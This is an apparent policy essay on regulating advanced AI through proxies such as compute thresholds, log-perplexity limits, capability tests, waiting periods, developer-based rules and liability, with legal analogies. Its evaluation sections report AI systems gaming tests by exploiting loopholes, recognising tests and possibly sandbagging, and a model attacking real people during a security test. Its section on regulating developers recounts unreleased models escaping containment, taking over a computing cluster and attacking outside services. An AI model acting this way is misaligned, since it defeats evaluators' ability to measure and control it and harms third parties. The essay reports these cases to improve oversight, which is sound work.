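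Developers do not always say in advance what result would cross a threshold. When Anthropic tested its Mythos 5.2 model for biological dangers, it gave participants 16 hours to complete a task with the model's help. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in that time without the model, as did 14 of 16 in another. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. But no team's report had ever scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached its higher biology threshold. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the decision but complains that Anthropic did not make clear what score would have changed it. If a developer decides what its results mean only after seeing them, it has a commercial reason to conclude that its model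 is below the threshold.

Even a numerical result can depend heavily on how evaluators score the test. METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. It used them to estimate the model's *time horizon*, the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a person would need. But the model often broke the rules or exploited loopholes. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider either number reliable, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. A law covering models with time horizons above 100 hours would have applied to this one only if those attempts counted as successes.

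### When a high score doesn't mean real help

Language models have outperformed experts on written tests about laboratory methods and biological knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomized trial so far of whether this ability helps beginners. The researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. A random half could use the internet but no AI. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests.

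The participants tried to complete five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used a virus that is common as a laboratory tool. Nobody taught the participants the methods, and they had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know who had used AI.

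| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Chance could easily have produced the difference on the main measure. On the cell-growing task, the people with AI did somewhat better and succeeded an average of about six days sooner. They were also more likely to reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis designed after the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all the tasks and estimated an uplift of about 1.4 for a typical task. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made people less successful, to 2.62.

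Several factors may explain why the models' good test scores did not lead to more success. Experts write biology test questions using the right technical terms, but a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. The models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. Laboratory work also depends on skills that are easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People who used AI more did not do better at growing cells.

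The trial is good evidence against a very large uplift for beginners from the models of mid-2025, but it does not show that those models were harmless. The researchers had planned for about 19 percent of people to succeed without AI and 40 percent with it, but the work proved much harder than expected. With so few successes, a trial of this size would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A real attacker would also face obstacles beyond those in the trial, such as obtaining materials and equipping a laboratory. The trial tested beginners, not trained biologists, and its models are now more than a year old. A regulator can't use the result to determine whether a model from late 2026 gives dangerous help.

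The same gap appears in software, where testing is much easier. A study in METR's *Notes*, a collection of its informal research, examined code that AI agents wrote to fix problems in real software projects. The code had passed a well-known automated test, but the projects' maintainers would have rejected about half of it. A rule based on that test would therefore overstate how much useful work the agents could do.

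Laboratory trials measure uplift better than written tests, but they are too slow to guide every release decision. During the eight-week biology trial, OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models, which the participants began to use. The results came out six months after the trial ended. A government could use written tests to decide which models need closer study and run occasional trials to check what the scores mean. It would have to accept some false alarms from the written tests, because waiting for trial results could leave a dangerous model in use for months.

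### When a model recognizes a test

A test is useful only if a model behaves in it as it would elsewhere, which has become less safe to assume. In November 2026 METR reported that recent models are getting better at telling tests of their behavior from tests of their ability. They often detect that a setting looks fake or that a task is a trap. OpenAI also found more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor. A model that detects a test might behave better than usual, or deliberately do badly on a test of a dangerous skill, which researchers call *sandbagging*.

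The effect can also make a model look less safe. OpenAI found that some models that think a lot about what a test is for obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* therefore warns that a test can make misbehavior seem either more or less common than it is, so evaluators can't just add a safety margin in one direction. But models that scored better on the test still tended to behave better in real use, so the scores remained useful for comparing models. A legal threshold needs more than a ranking, because it depends on the score itself.

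A model can also be wrong about whether it is in a test. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. When researchers replayed the situation in simulations, the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated too. It frequently attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recommends that evaluators treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model seems to believe that nothing is real. Otherwise a developer could dismiss almost any alarming result by saying that the model thought the situation wasn't real.

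Developers are trying to make their tests more realistic. OpenAI has models continue real conversations, with identifying details removed, and uses other AI systems to search for situations in which a model misbehaves. It concedes that a setting one generation of models can't distinguish from real use may be obviously artificial to the next. If a legislature wrote a particular test into law, models would therefore probably become able to recognize it, and developers could also train their models to pass it. A regulator would need the power to change the tests without a new law and to keep some of them secret.

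### Limiting log-perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that developers agree on limits based on log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The calculation uses the probability that the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i$$

Here *n* is the number of pieces and *p* is the probability the model gave to each. A model that gave every correct piece a probability of 1 would score 0. The third column below converts each score *L* back into a typical probability by calculating *e* to the power of −*L*, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as most researchers do.

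| Model or range | Log-perplexity on OpenAI's own code | Typical probability given to the correct next piece | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| Range not yet reached when OpenAI wrote | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown, but probably major new capabilities |

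Under the proposal, developers would commit not to go below a certain log-perplexity until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. For example, they might first have to find a replacement for *chain-of-thought monitoring*, the practice of checking a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. They would then agree on the next limit. OpenAI would combine log-perplexity with other measurements. It has not named a number for the first limit.

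A limit on log-perplexity would avoid a major weakness of compute thresholds. If a person or an AI system finds a way to train a better model with the same number of operations, log-perplexity falls even though the operation count does not change. According to Mowshowitz, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity called log-perplexity a much better measure than compute alone for this reason. Developers can also track log-perplexity during training, so they could stop before reaching a limit. Capability evaluations usually come later, once the developer has a model that can attempt the tasks.

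OpenAI acknowledges four weaknesses. One is that developers use different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Developers also divide text into pieces of different lengths, and a model has more to predict in a longer piece. Suppose one company's model has a loss of 0.8 per piece, with pieces that average four bytes (a byte is roughly one letter of English), and another's has a loss of 0.9 per piece, with pieces that average five. The second model looks worse, but it predicts the text better, because its loss per byte is 0.18 and the first model's is 0.20.

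Microsoft has shown that two companies can get around this problem by cooperating. It used OpenAI's test data and method of dividing text to measure its own MAI-2 Base model, which scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI work, suggested that other companies report their scores per byte. They would also need shared test data, and a developer that had the data could cheat by training on it or by leaving similar text out of its training. Leaving out similar text would raise the model's score and keep it above the limit without making the model less capable at other things.

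Another weakness is that log-perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about. OpenAI says nobody could tell beforehand which abilities would appear at which score, so a score of 0.70 would not show whether a model could design a virus, automate AI research or do something that nobody has thought to test. Mowshowitz also questions how closely the mathematics breakthrough was related to the fall to 0.76, since almost everything about OpenAI's models was improving at the same time. A single breakthrough at one company is also weak evidence for setting a legal threshold.

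OpenAI also does not know the floor, the part of the loss that no model could remove. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed about a quarter of the avoidable loss if the floor were 0.3, and almost half if it were 0.6. As models approach the floor, the same drop in loss will represent a larger improvement in the model, so limits spaced equally in loss would not be spaced equally in capability.

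Log-perplexity's most damaging weakness is that it leaves out what developers do after the main training run. It barely changed between GPT-4 and the far more capable GPT-5.2, so a limit that allowed GPT-4 with any room to spare would probably have allowed GPT-5.2 too. A developer that reached a limit could also stop its main training run there and use its remaining compute for post-training, which would improve the model without changing its official score.

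Log-perplexity is therefore better as a warning than as a limit on its own. Regulators can learn from a sudden fall that something important has changed in a developer's training, and they could respond by testing the model more thoroughly. They might not have long to do it. METR calculated from OpenAI's published figures that log-perplexity fell at a rate of about 0.156 a year for most of 2026. At that rate, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months.

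### Delaying the use of AI to build AI

Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days targets automated AI research. Diario TI reports that a qualified agency could extend the wait and that safety work would be exempt. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* likens Anthropic's 14-day trial to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The idea is to keep each model from speeding up work on its successor before people have had time to examine that model.

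The danger is real enough to prepare for, though nobody knows how close it is. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, note that the length of programming task that AI models can complete has doubled about every seven months. In a simple METR forecast, AI does more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032. But it is less clear how fast models are improving at *research taste*, the ability to decide which experiments are worth running. Shortages of compute or data might also keep progress near its current pace even as companies automate more of the work. Fist and Khan favor inexpensive preparations that would still make sense if the danger turned out smaller than the companies fear.

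This rule uses time as a proxy for understanding the model, but a company may not learn anything important in 60 days. If its researchers run only tests that the model recognizes as tests, they could finish the wait with false confidence. A waiting period would work better if it lasted at least 60 days and ended only once the company had produced specific evidence.

The exemption for safety work is valuable because AI systems already help with it. In one project that Fist and Khan describe, Anthropic's models proposed and tested ideas about an open problem in AI safety for several days. They achieved a 97 percent improvement, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time. Banning such work for 90 days after each new model would slow the safety research that the wait is meant to allow time for.

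But much of the work on safety also makes models more capable. A model that follows instructions reliably is safer and is also a better research assistant. A program that identifies why a model cheats on programming tasks can help its developer train a model that completes them properly. Even fixing a simple bug in the software that runs experiments would help both kinds of work. A company could truthfully describe a large share of its research as safety research, and an inspector would have to judge the purpose of thousands of small jobs. A narrower exemption, perhaps for testing and monitoring the new model itself, would be easier to enforce but would exclude some useful research.

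The rule also needs a clear starting date. The AI Futures Project made a similar proposal, to bar AI systems from AI research until nine months after their training, and one reader objected that it is hard to say when training ends. Developers often keep improving a model for months, and a company could start the nine months early by declaring an unfinished version complete. Amodei's version applies to a *much more capable* model, so it also depends on a measure of capability. A company that improved its model in many small steps might never trigger a wait, even if the last version was far more capable than the first.

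To check compliance, inspectors would have to go inside the company and examine its records of which models its researchers used. Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily let in outside evaluators, but another reader of the AI Futures Project post noted that a company can withdraw such access just when it begins to matter. A waiting period would be hard to enforce unless inspectors had a legal right to enter, as bank examiners do.

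### Regulating the developer instead of the model

A government could also base its rules on the company that builds a model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose placing duties on the few large companies that develop the most advanced AI, identified by measures such as their spending on AI research and development. They argue that much of the risk comes from how a company operates, including how well it protects its models from theft and how it uses them internally. A rule about individual models also has to change whenever developers find a new way to build them.

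An incident in July 2026 supports their view. Fist and Khan recount that several copies of unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of their closed environment, took over one of OpenAI's computing clusters, and attacked outside services, including the AI company Hugging Face. A law that applied only when a company released a model would not have covered this, but a duty on the company to keep its internal systems secure could have.

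A developer-based trigger would also remove one of the easiest ways around a compute threshold. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 fell below the threshold in the California and New York laws. A spending trigger would cover all of a large company's models, whether it made them with one huge training run, distillation or extensive post-training. Spending is probably a better measure than revenue, which both states use to decide which developers have the heaviest duties. A new company with billions of dollars from investors might train a leading model before it sold anything.

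The main weakness of regulating only developers that spend above a set limit is that small organizations can also create dangerous models. A university laboratory could train a specialized biological model on a modest budget, and a criminal group could remove the safety training from a model whose weights a large company had published. This problem will get worse as the cost of reaching a given capability falls, because more developers will be able to reach that capability while spending less than a limit set high enough to exempt small businesses. Amodei's proposed law has the same gap because it would apply only to the leading companies.

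The spending trigger can also cover companies that present little danger. A carmaker might spend billions on AI for driving without building anything that could help with a biological weapon. The government could count only spending on general-purpose models, but companies would then have a reason to classify some of their costs as something else.

Lawmakers who know which companies to regulate must still decide what to require of them. If the law requires a report on the risks of each model, the report becomes a new proxy for safety. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a report that an unwilling company would find hard to game. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and kept a separate one for its own decisions. A company that wants to be safe will learn something from writing an honest report, but a company that only wants to comply can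 submit a report without changing how it works. A developer-based trigger is therefore a good way to choose which companies to inspect, but regulators still need evaluations or inspections to find out whether those companies are safe.

### Making developers pay for harm

*Liability* means a person or company has to pay for harm they cause. It comes closest to the target because courts consider actual injuries instead of buildings, chips or test scores. A developer doesn't have to pay for training a large model that hurts nobody, but even a small developer can be liable if its model helps someone shut down a power grid. The government also doesn't need to predict which capabilities will be dangerous, because each company has a financial reason to look for dangers in its own models.

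Amodei supports keeping the existing liability rules, under which companies must pay when they fail to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's view that complying with an AI safety law should not protect a company from lawsuits. Both think liability alone is not enough.

A lawsuit comes after the harm, which is acceptable when money can compensate for the loss. If a faulty AI system deletes a company's files, the company can collect damages and the developer will probably be more careful next time. Nobody could compensate the victims of an engineered epidemic, and after a permanent loss of control over AI there might be no court to hear the case. The threat of a lawsuit can prevent such harms only if it changes what developers do beforehand.

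That threat is weakest for the largest harms because a company can't pay more than it has:

$$\text{expected payment} = p \times \min(D, A)$$

Here *p* is the chance of the accident, *D* is the damage it would do and *A* is the value of the developer's assets. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, and its developer has assets of $100 billion. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the expected payment is $1 billion. A developer that cared only about money would spend up to $1 billion to remove the danger, although that would prevent $10 billion in expected damage. If the victims had a 50 percent chance of winning in court, the developer would spend no more than $500 million.

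Some victims never sue. A reader of the AI Futures Project post pointed out that Hugging Face, the main victim of the July incident, has since agreed to be bought by Nvidia, which the reader thinks makes a lawsuit unlikely. Others might not know that an AI system was involved, or might be unable to show which company's model an attacker used. People also disagree about who should pay. Another reader argued that liability should always fall on the user, because the user decides what the model does. That rule would give developers much less reason to be careful, and it would not work for a system that acted without a user's instructions.

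Compulsory insurance could cover damages even if the developer went bankrupt, and an insurer could charge careless companies more. But insurers usually set prices from past claims, and nobody has records of AI catastrophes, so they would have to estimate the danger from test results, security inspections and the developer's own reports. A court deciding whether a company took reasonable care would probably look at the same evidence. Liability therefore also relies on proxies, although judges and insurers can choose new ones without waiting for a legislature.

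### Comparing the options

Koessler and colleagues compare compute, capability and risk thresholds by how closely they track harm and how easy they are to measure. The table extends this comparison to the other options and adds two criteria, how early each option gives a warning and how hard it is to game. The ratings are rough judgments and assume that a regulator applies each rule by itself.

| Rule | Closeness to harm | Early warning | Ease of checking | Resistance to gaming |
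|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute limit | Low | High, because developers can estimate compute before training | High, with help from companies that rent out chips | Medium, because of distillation and post-training |
| Log-perplexity limit | Low to medium | Medium, during the main training run | Medium, if developers share test data | Low to medium, because of post-training and the choice of training data |
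| Capability evaluation | Medium to high | Low to medium, because testers need a working model | Low to medium, because good tests are slow and models recognize them | Low to medium, unless outsiders run tests that change often |
| Waiting period | Medium for automated AI research, low for other dangers | Medium, before a model helps to build the next one | Low without inspectors inside the company | Low, because safety and capability work overlap |
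| Developer size or spending | Low | High, before a company trains its next model | High | Medium, because companies can reclassify costs |
| Liability | High | None, except through fear of a lawsuit | Low, because courts must establish cause and fault | Medium, because injuries are hard to hide but a company may be unable to pay |

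## Writing a proxy rule that keeps working

Every option for regulating AI relies on some proxy, and any proxy can stop working. A legislature can prepare by writing a law that helps officials notice when a proxy fails and lets them correct it. Several existing laws have provisions that help, but each has gaps.

### Stating the purpose

A *purpose clause* is a passage in a law that explains what the law is for. *The governance misspecification problem* recommends one for any compute threshold that people are likely to challenge in court. The clause reminds officials that compute matters only because of what it indicates, so they are less likely to treat lower compute as a success in itself. It can also instruct judges to read every other provision in light of that purpose. The paper argues that even judges who normally follow a law's literal words would have to obey that instruction.

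Suppose a law bans "upgrading" data centers, and an owner replaces a broken server with a newer one. If a purpose clause says that the law is meant only to limit computing power, a judge could ask whether the new server is faster. But a purpose clause can't bring a dangerous AI model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations under a rule whose threshold is 10^26. The paper acknowledges that there is little research on whether purpose clauses make laws more effective, although courts have relied on them in important decisions.

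A law's purpose can determine whether courts uphold it. In 1976 California stopped approving new nuclear power plants until the federal government approved a proven way to dispose of their most dangerous waste. Two utilities sued, arguing that only the federal government may regulate nuclear safety. In 1983 the US Supreme Court agreed with that principle but upheld the moratorium because it accepted that California's concern was cost. A plant with nowhere to send its waste might have to shut down, which would be expensive for its customers. The court said a moratorium based on safety would have been invalid. Cooley notes that the White House has urged Congress to override state AI laws. If Congress reserved AI safety for the federal government, a state freeze based on electricity costs might survive where one based on AI risk would not.

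The purpose also has to be specific enough for someone to check whether the rule serves it. The EU AI Act's preamble comes close with its standard that thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and risk. An official could examine a threshold and conclude that it doesn't meet that standard. The federal moratorium bill deals with electricity prices, jobs and catastrophe together, which would give a judge little guidance in a doubtful case.

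### Letting a closer test decide

In a *two-stage trigger*, an easily applied measure selects cases and a closer examination decides what happens to them. The EU has the most developed version for AI. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer has two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows that training a model will take more than 10^25 operations. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should estimate the total before the main training run starts, and the estimate can be off by up to 30 percent.

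The developer can argue in its notification that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but it has to supply the evidence, such as test results and details of the model's size and training data. Under the guidelines, the developer cannot argue that a highly capable model needs no supervision because its safeguards are good. This is sensible, since someone still has to check that the safeguards work.

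When the Commission designates a model that is below the threshold, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

The EU's second stage compares models with one another, which is its weakness. The guidelines say the level of the "most advanced" models will change over time, so a model that could help someone make a weapon might escape the extra duties once enough better models existed. A second stage meant to catch dangerous models would test for the dangerous capability itself.

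New York's law had more of a second stage before the state amended it in March 2026. The original version barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required a yearly outside audit. Cooley reports that the amendment removed both provisions. Large developers must still assess their models and report the results, but the law no longer requires them to hold back a model that does badly.

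A model could cause harm while it is being examined, so Heim and Koessler would let a compute threshold trigger some precautions immediately, as long as the developer can drop them if they turn out to be unnecessary. Extra protection against theft of the model's weights would qualify, since the developer can relax it later but can't recover stolen weights.

### Changing the number

A threshold that only a legislature can change will often be out of date. The EU therefore lets the Commission change its threshold through a *delegated act*, a regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within a few months. *Article 51* of the AI Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission can also amend the annex that lists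 the criteria for designating models below the threshold.

The Commission has made little use of these powers so far. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. Work on the designation criteria was also a low priority, according to an internal document described in Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026).

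By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions in the state's AI law, including the threshold of 10^26 operations, but only the legislature can change them. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, whether the definition is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. These are good reasons to keep an operation count, but they could also lead the department to prefer a measure that is easy to check over one that identifies danger better.

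An earlier California bill, *SB 1047*, would have gone further by requiring a state agency to update the bill's definition by regulation every year, with a new board's approval. The governor vetoed it in 2024. New York's law gives a new office in the Department of Financial Services broad power to write regulations, including additional reporting requirements. But the threshold is in the law itself, so the office probably can't change it.

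US federal agencies face a further delay. They normally have to publish a proposed rule, consider public comments and then wait 30 days after publishing the final version. An agency can sometimes issue an *interim final rule*, which takes effect immediately, before the agency considers comments, as the Commerce Department did when it tightened its chip controls in 2023. *The governance misspecification problem* warns that courts may strike down such shortcuts if agencies use them too ambitiously.

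A legislature could reduce that risk by approving a range in advance. For instance, it might let an agency set a threshold anywhere between 10^24 and 10^27 operations but reserve for itself any change outside that range. The agency should be able to raise the threshold as well as lower it. Heim and Koessler note that the covered models might turn out to be harmless, or that the burden on small organizations might grow.

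### Adding related projects together

An *anti-avoidance clause* stops people from avoiding a limit by splitting one project into several. The federal moratorium bill has one for connected or adjoining sites, and the Dutch ban on large data centers would need one if it relied on power alone.

For AI models, the clause has to connect training runs instead of buildings. The California and New York laws do this by counting fine-tuning. The EU guidelines treat everything a developer does to a model after the main run as part of the same model. They also count the computing used to generate private training data, including data the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 answers with a model and trains on the best ten, the developer must count the computing for all 100.

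This covers part of the computing behind distillation, but the guidelines exclude the operations used to train the large model, which are usually far more numerous.

Rules are harder to write when different companies work on the same model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. This spares thousands of small businesses that adapt existing models. But if three unrelated companies each added 30 percent, none would take on those duties. A stricter clause could add up all the changes, but the last company would then have to find out what every earlier one had done.

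A company could also stay under a revenue threshold by putting its AI work in a subsidiary that earns nothing. California and New York prevent this by counting the revenue of a developer's affiliates when they decide whether the developer is large enough for the heaviest duties.

### Lists and catch-all rules

A legislature can list the things it wants to control, or write a general description that covers things nobody has invented yet. The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty that took effect in 1997, does both.

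The treaty has three lists of chemicals, called *schedules*. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with few or no peaceful uses, such as the nerve agents sarin and VX. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry uses in large quantities, such as phosgene, which was used as a poison gas in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. The schedules determine most of what governments must declare and what inspectors examine.

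The ban itself applies whether or not a chemical is on the schedules. Under the *general purpose criterion*, any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and has a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Chlorine is not on any schedule because water companies and factories use huge amounts of it, but it is a chemical weapon when a government drops it on a town. International investigators concluded that Syria did this at Douma in 2018.

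The Novichok nerve agents, which Soviet chemists developed in secret, show why the general purpose criterion was necessary. In March 2018 attackers used one against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in England, and his daughter. No Novichok was on the schedules then, but the criterion already made it illegal to use one as a weapon. In November 2019 the treaty's members agreed to add several groups of these agents to Schedule 1, and the change took effect in June 2020. That August, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent. The treaty's inspectors found that it resembled the newly listed chemicals but was not on the list. The criterion still banned its use as a weapon.

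The criterion could not have replaced the schedules, though, because it depends on what the owner intends, and an inspector who finds a tank of chemicals can't see that. The treaty works reasonably well on this point because it uses the schedules to decide where to inspect and the criterion to decide what is illegal.

Catch-all rules cause more difficulty when people can be imprisoned for breaking them. By the 1980s, American chemists were slightly altering illegal drugs to make new ones that no law listed. Congress responded with the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986, which covers any substance meant for people to consume whose chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a strictly controlled drug. In most courts, prosecutors must also show that the substance has a similar effect or that the seller claimed or intended that it would.

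Defendants have objected that "substantially similar" is too vague. The US Constitution requires a criminal law to give people fair notice of what it forbids, and chemists have no agreed test for whether two molecules are substantially similar. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a federal judge in Colorado accepted the objection after scientists disagreed about whether a drug called AET was similar enough, but most courts have upheld the Act. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that a defendant knew the substance was illegal or knew the features that made it an analogue. The court said this requirement eased the concern about vagueness because it protects people who could not have known they were breaking the law.

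Sellers also exploited the Act's wording by labeling their products "not for human consumption". A catch-all rule is harder to avoid than a list, but people can still try to get around its terms.

An AI law that punished anyone for creating a model "substantially similar" to a dangerous one would invite the same objection, since developers might not know what a model could do until they had tested it. The EU's power to designate models avoids much of this problem, because officials decide that a particular model needs extra precautions and the developer's additional duties follow from that decision.

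### What flexibility costs

Companies find it hard to plan when officials can change a rule. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) compares a fixed rule, which a regulator announces in advance, with a standard, such as "take due care", which the regulator makes precise only after seeing what companies have done. A company facing a standard has to guess how much to do, wasting money if it does too much and risking expensive changes later if it does too little.

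A standard lets the regulator learn from how companies behave. In the paper's model, a precaution brings the public a benefit σ and is worth requiring only if it costs a company less than σ. The regulator doesn't know whether the cost is low or high. If many small companies take the precaution voluntarily, the regulator can infer that the cost is probably low and require the precaution of everyone.

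A large company can exploit this. Suppose the benefit is $10 million, the low cost is $6 million, and adding the precaution later costs another $5 million. A single dominant company with low costs could simply do nothing. By the time the regulator acted, the precaution would cost $11 million, more than it was worth, so the regulator would not require it. In general, waiting pays for such a company when

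$$c_L + a > \sigma$$

where *c_L* is the low cost and *a* is the extra cost of adding the precaution later. A rule announced at the start would prevent this.

Kotowski and colleagues find that standards do best when regulators are very uncertain about costs and changes are cheap. AI regulators are very uncertain about costs, but only a few companies build the leading models, so each might influence a standard through its own behavior. Regulators could reasonably keep reporting requirements flexible, since companies can change reports cheaply. They could fix in advance any requirements that affect how companies design their models or security.

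Flexibility also gives officials more discretion, which they may use to favor some companies. Economists call it *capture* when a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. The risk is high in AI because regulators get much of their information from developers, who will lobby over proposed changes to a threshold. A legislature can reduce this risk by making officials publish the evidence for each change and by paying for tests that developers do not control.

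### Reviews and end dates

Many laws require agencies to check periodically whether a rule is working. *The governance misspecification problem* reports that these reviews are often ineffective because agencies treat them as a formality, but that they often work well outside the United States. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises the government on its procedures, and the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, still recommend them. This suggests that the usual American reviews need a better design.

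Regulators could improve a proxy rule by requiring evidence about the cases it leaves out. In the earlier invented example, a compute threshold missed four dangerous models among the 80 it did not cover. A review of only the covered models would find none of the four. If reviewers instead tested 20 of the 80 at random, and the tests were always right, they would have about a 69 percent chance of finding at least one. Testing 40 would raise the chance to 94 percent.

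A legislature can also make a rule expire on a fixed date unless legislators vote to renew it. This forces a decision, but a divided legislature might let a good rule lapse. New York's freeze on large data centers ends after one year, whether or not officials have finished their studies.

Other laws end when someone meets a condition. This fits the purpose better if the condition is achievable and someone is responsible for checking it. Ending California's nuclear moratorium required a federal decision about waste, and decades later the condition was still unmet. Similarly, disagreement over union jobs could keep the federal data center moratorium in place even if Congress solved the problem of dangerous models.

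### Redrafting a data center moratorium

A legislature worried about both electricity costs and dangerous AI could replace a moratorium with two rules. The numbers in this draft are examples, and the legislature would need evidence to choose its own.

| Provision | Rule on electricity costs | Rule on dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep households from paying for power plants and grid upgrades that large new users need | Keep general-purpose AI models from helping with biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure, and from automating AI research without adequate control |
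| First stage | Any new grid connection of 20 megawatts or more | Any developer that spends over $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI, any model above 10^25 operations, and any model the agency designates |
| Second stage | A study of the project's effect on the grid | Tests for each capability named in the purpose |
| Consequence | The user pays for the upgrades it needs and waits only if power is short | Limits on training, internal use or release, depending on the results |
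| What counts together | Sites with the same owner or a shared power supply | Affiliates' spending, and all later training of the same model |
| Who can change the number | The utility regulator, between 10 and 50 megawatts | The agency, between 10^24 and 10^27 operations |
| Review | Every two years, using household bills | Every year, including tests of randomly chosen models that the rule does not cover |
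| End | Any pause ends when the study is complete, or after a year | Limits on a model end when tests show that its safeguards work; the whole rule expires after five years unless renewed |

The *electricity rule* drops the moratorium's tests for liquid cooling and powerful server racks, which indicate what kind of computing a site does but not how much it adds to other people's bills. The rule covers any large user, not just data centers, because a steel mill that needs 100 megawatts may require the same new power lines. Because the rule aims to make users pay their costs, a project that pays them can go ahead. The rule also omits the federal bill's ban on chip exports, since a chip sold abroad uses no local electricity.

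The *capability rule* covers a developer that trains a dangerous model in an old data center but not a hospital that builds a new one, because the rule does not limit buildings. Any one of its three triggers is enough, so it covers a large company's distilled model even if training took few operations. Testing happens before a company uses a model widely for its own research, because waiting for a release would be too late to control automated AI research. Small biological models would need a separate law.

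Under the capability rule, data center owners would only have to report their chips and their customers' largest training runs, instead of their water use, energy use and noise. Officials could use these reports to check what developers said about their own models.

Someone who supports the moratorium because it might slow all AI development could fairly object that this draft is weaker. The capability rule slows only models that fail a test, and its tests could miss dangers nobody has thought of. A legislature that wants delay for its own sake should say so in the purpose clause and limit the computing power that companies use for AI research.

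### Signs that a rule is missing its target

Officials can watch for several warnings after a rule takes effect:

- The proxy falls while the danger spreads. American methamphetamine laboratories became rarer as the drug became cheaper and purer. For AI, officials could compare the number of new data centers with the cost of the cheapest model that passes a test of a dangerous skill.
- Projects cluster just under the limit. Suppose developers used to propose about ten data centers a year between 45 and 50 megawatts and ten between 50 and 55. If a 50-megawatt limit changes those numbers to 25 and two, developers are probably designing around it. The cluster matters most when a project just under the limit is about as harmful as one just over it, as with AI models.
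- Exemptions multiply. New York's AI law exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities, which may be harmless. If companies started to move their training runs into exempt institutions, or if each new session of the legislature added another exemption, the rule would cover less and less of the danger.
- The closer test never changes anything. If officials clear every model that a threshold selects, the threshold may be too low or the test too easy. Testing some models below the threshold would help them tell which.
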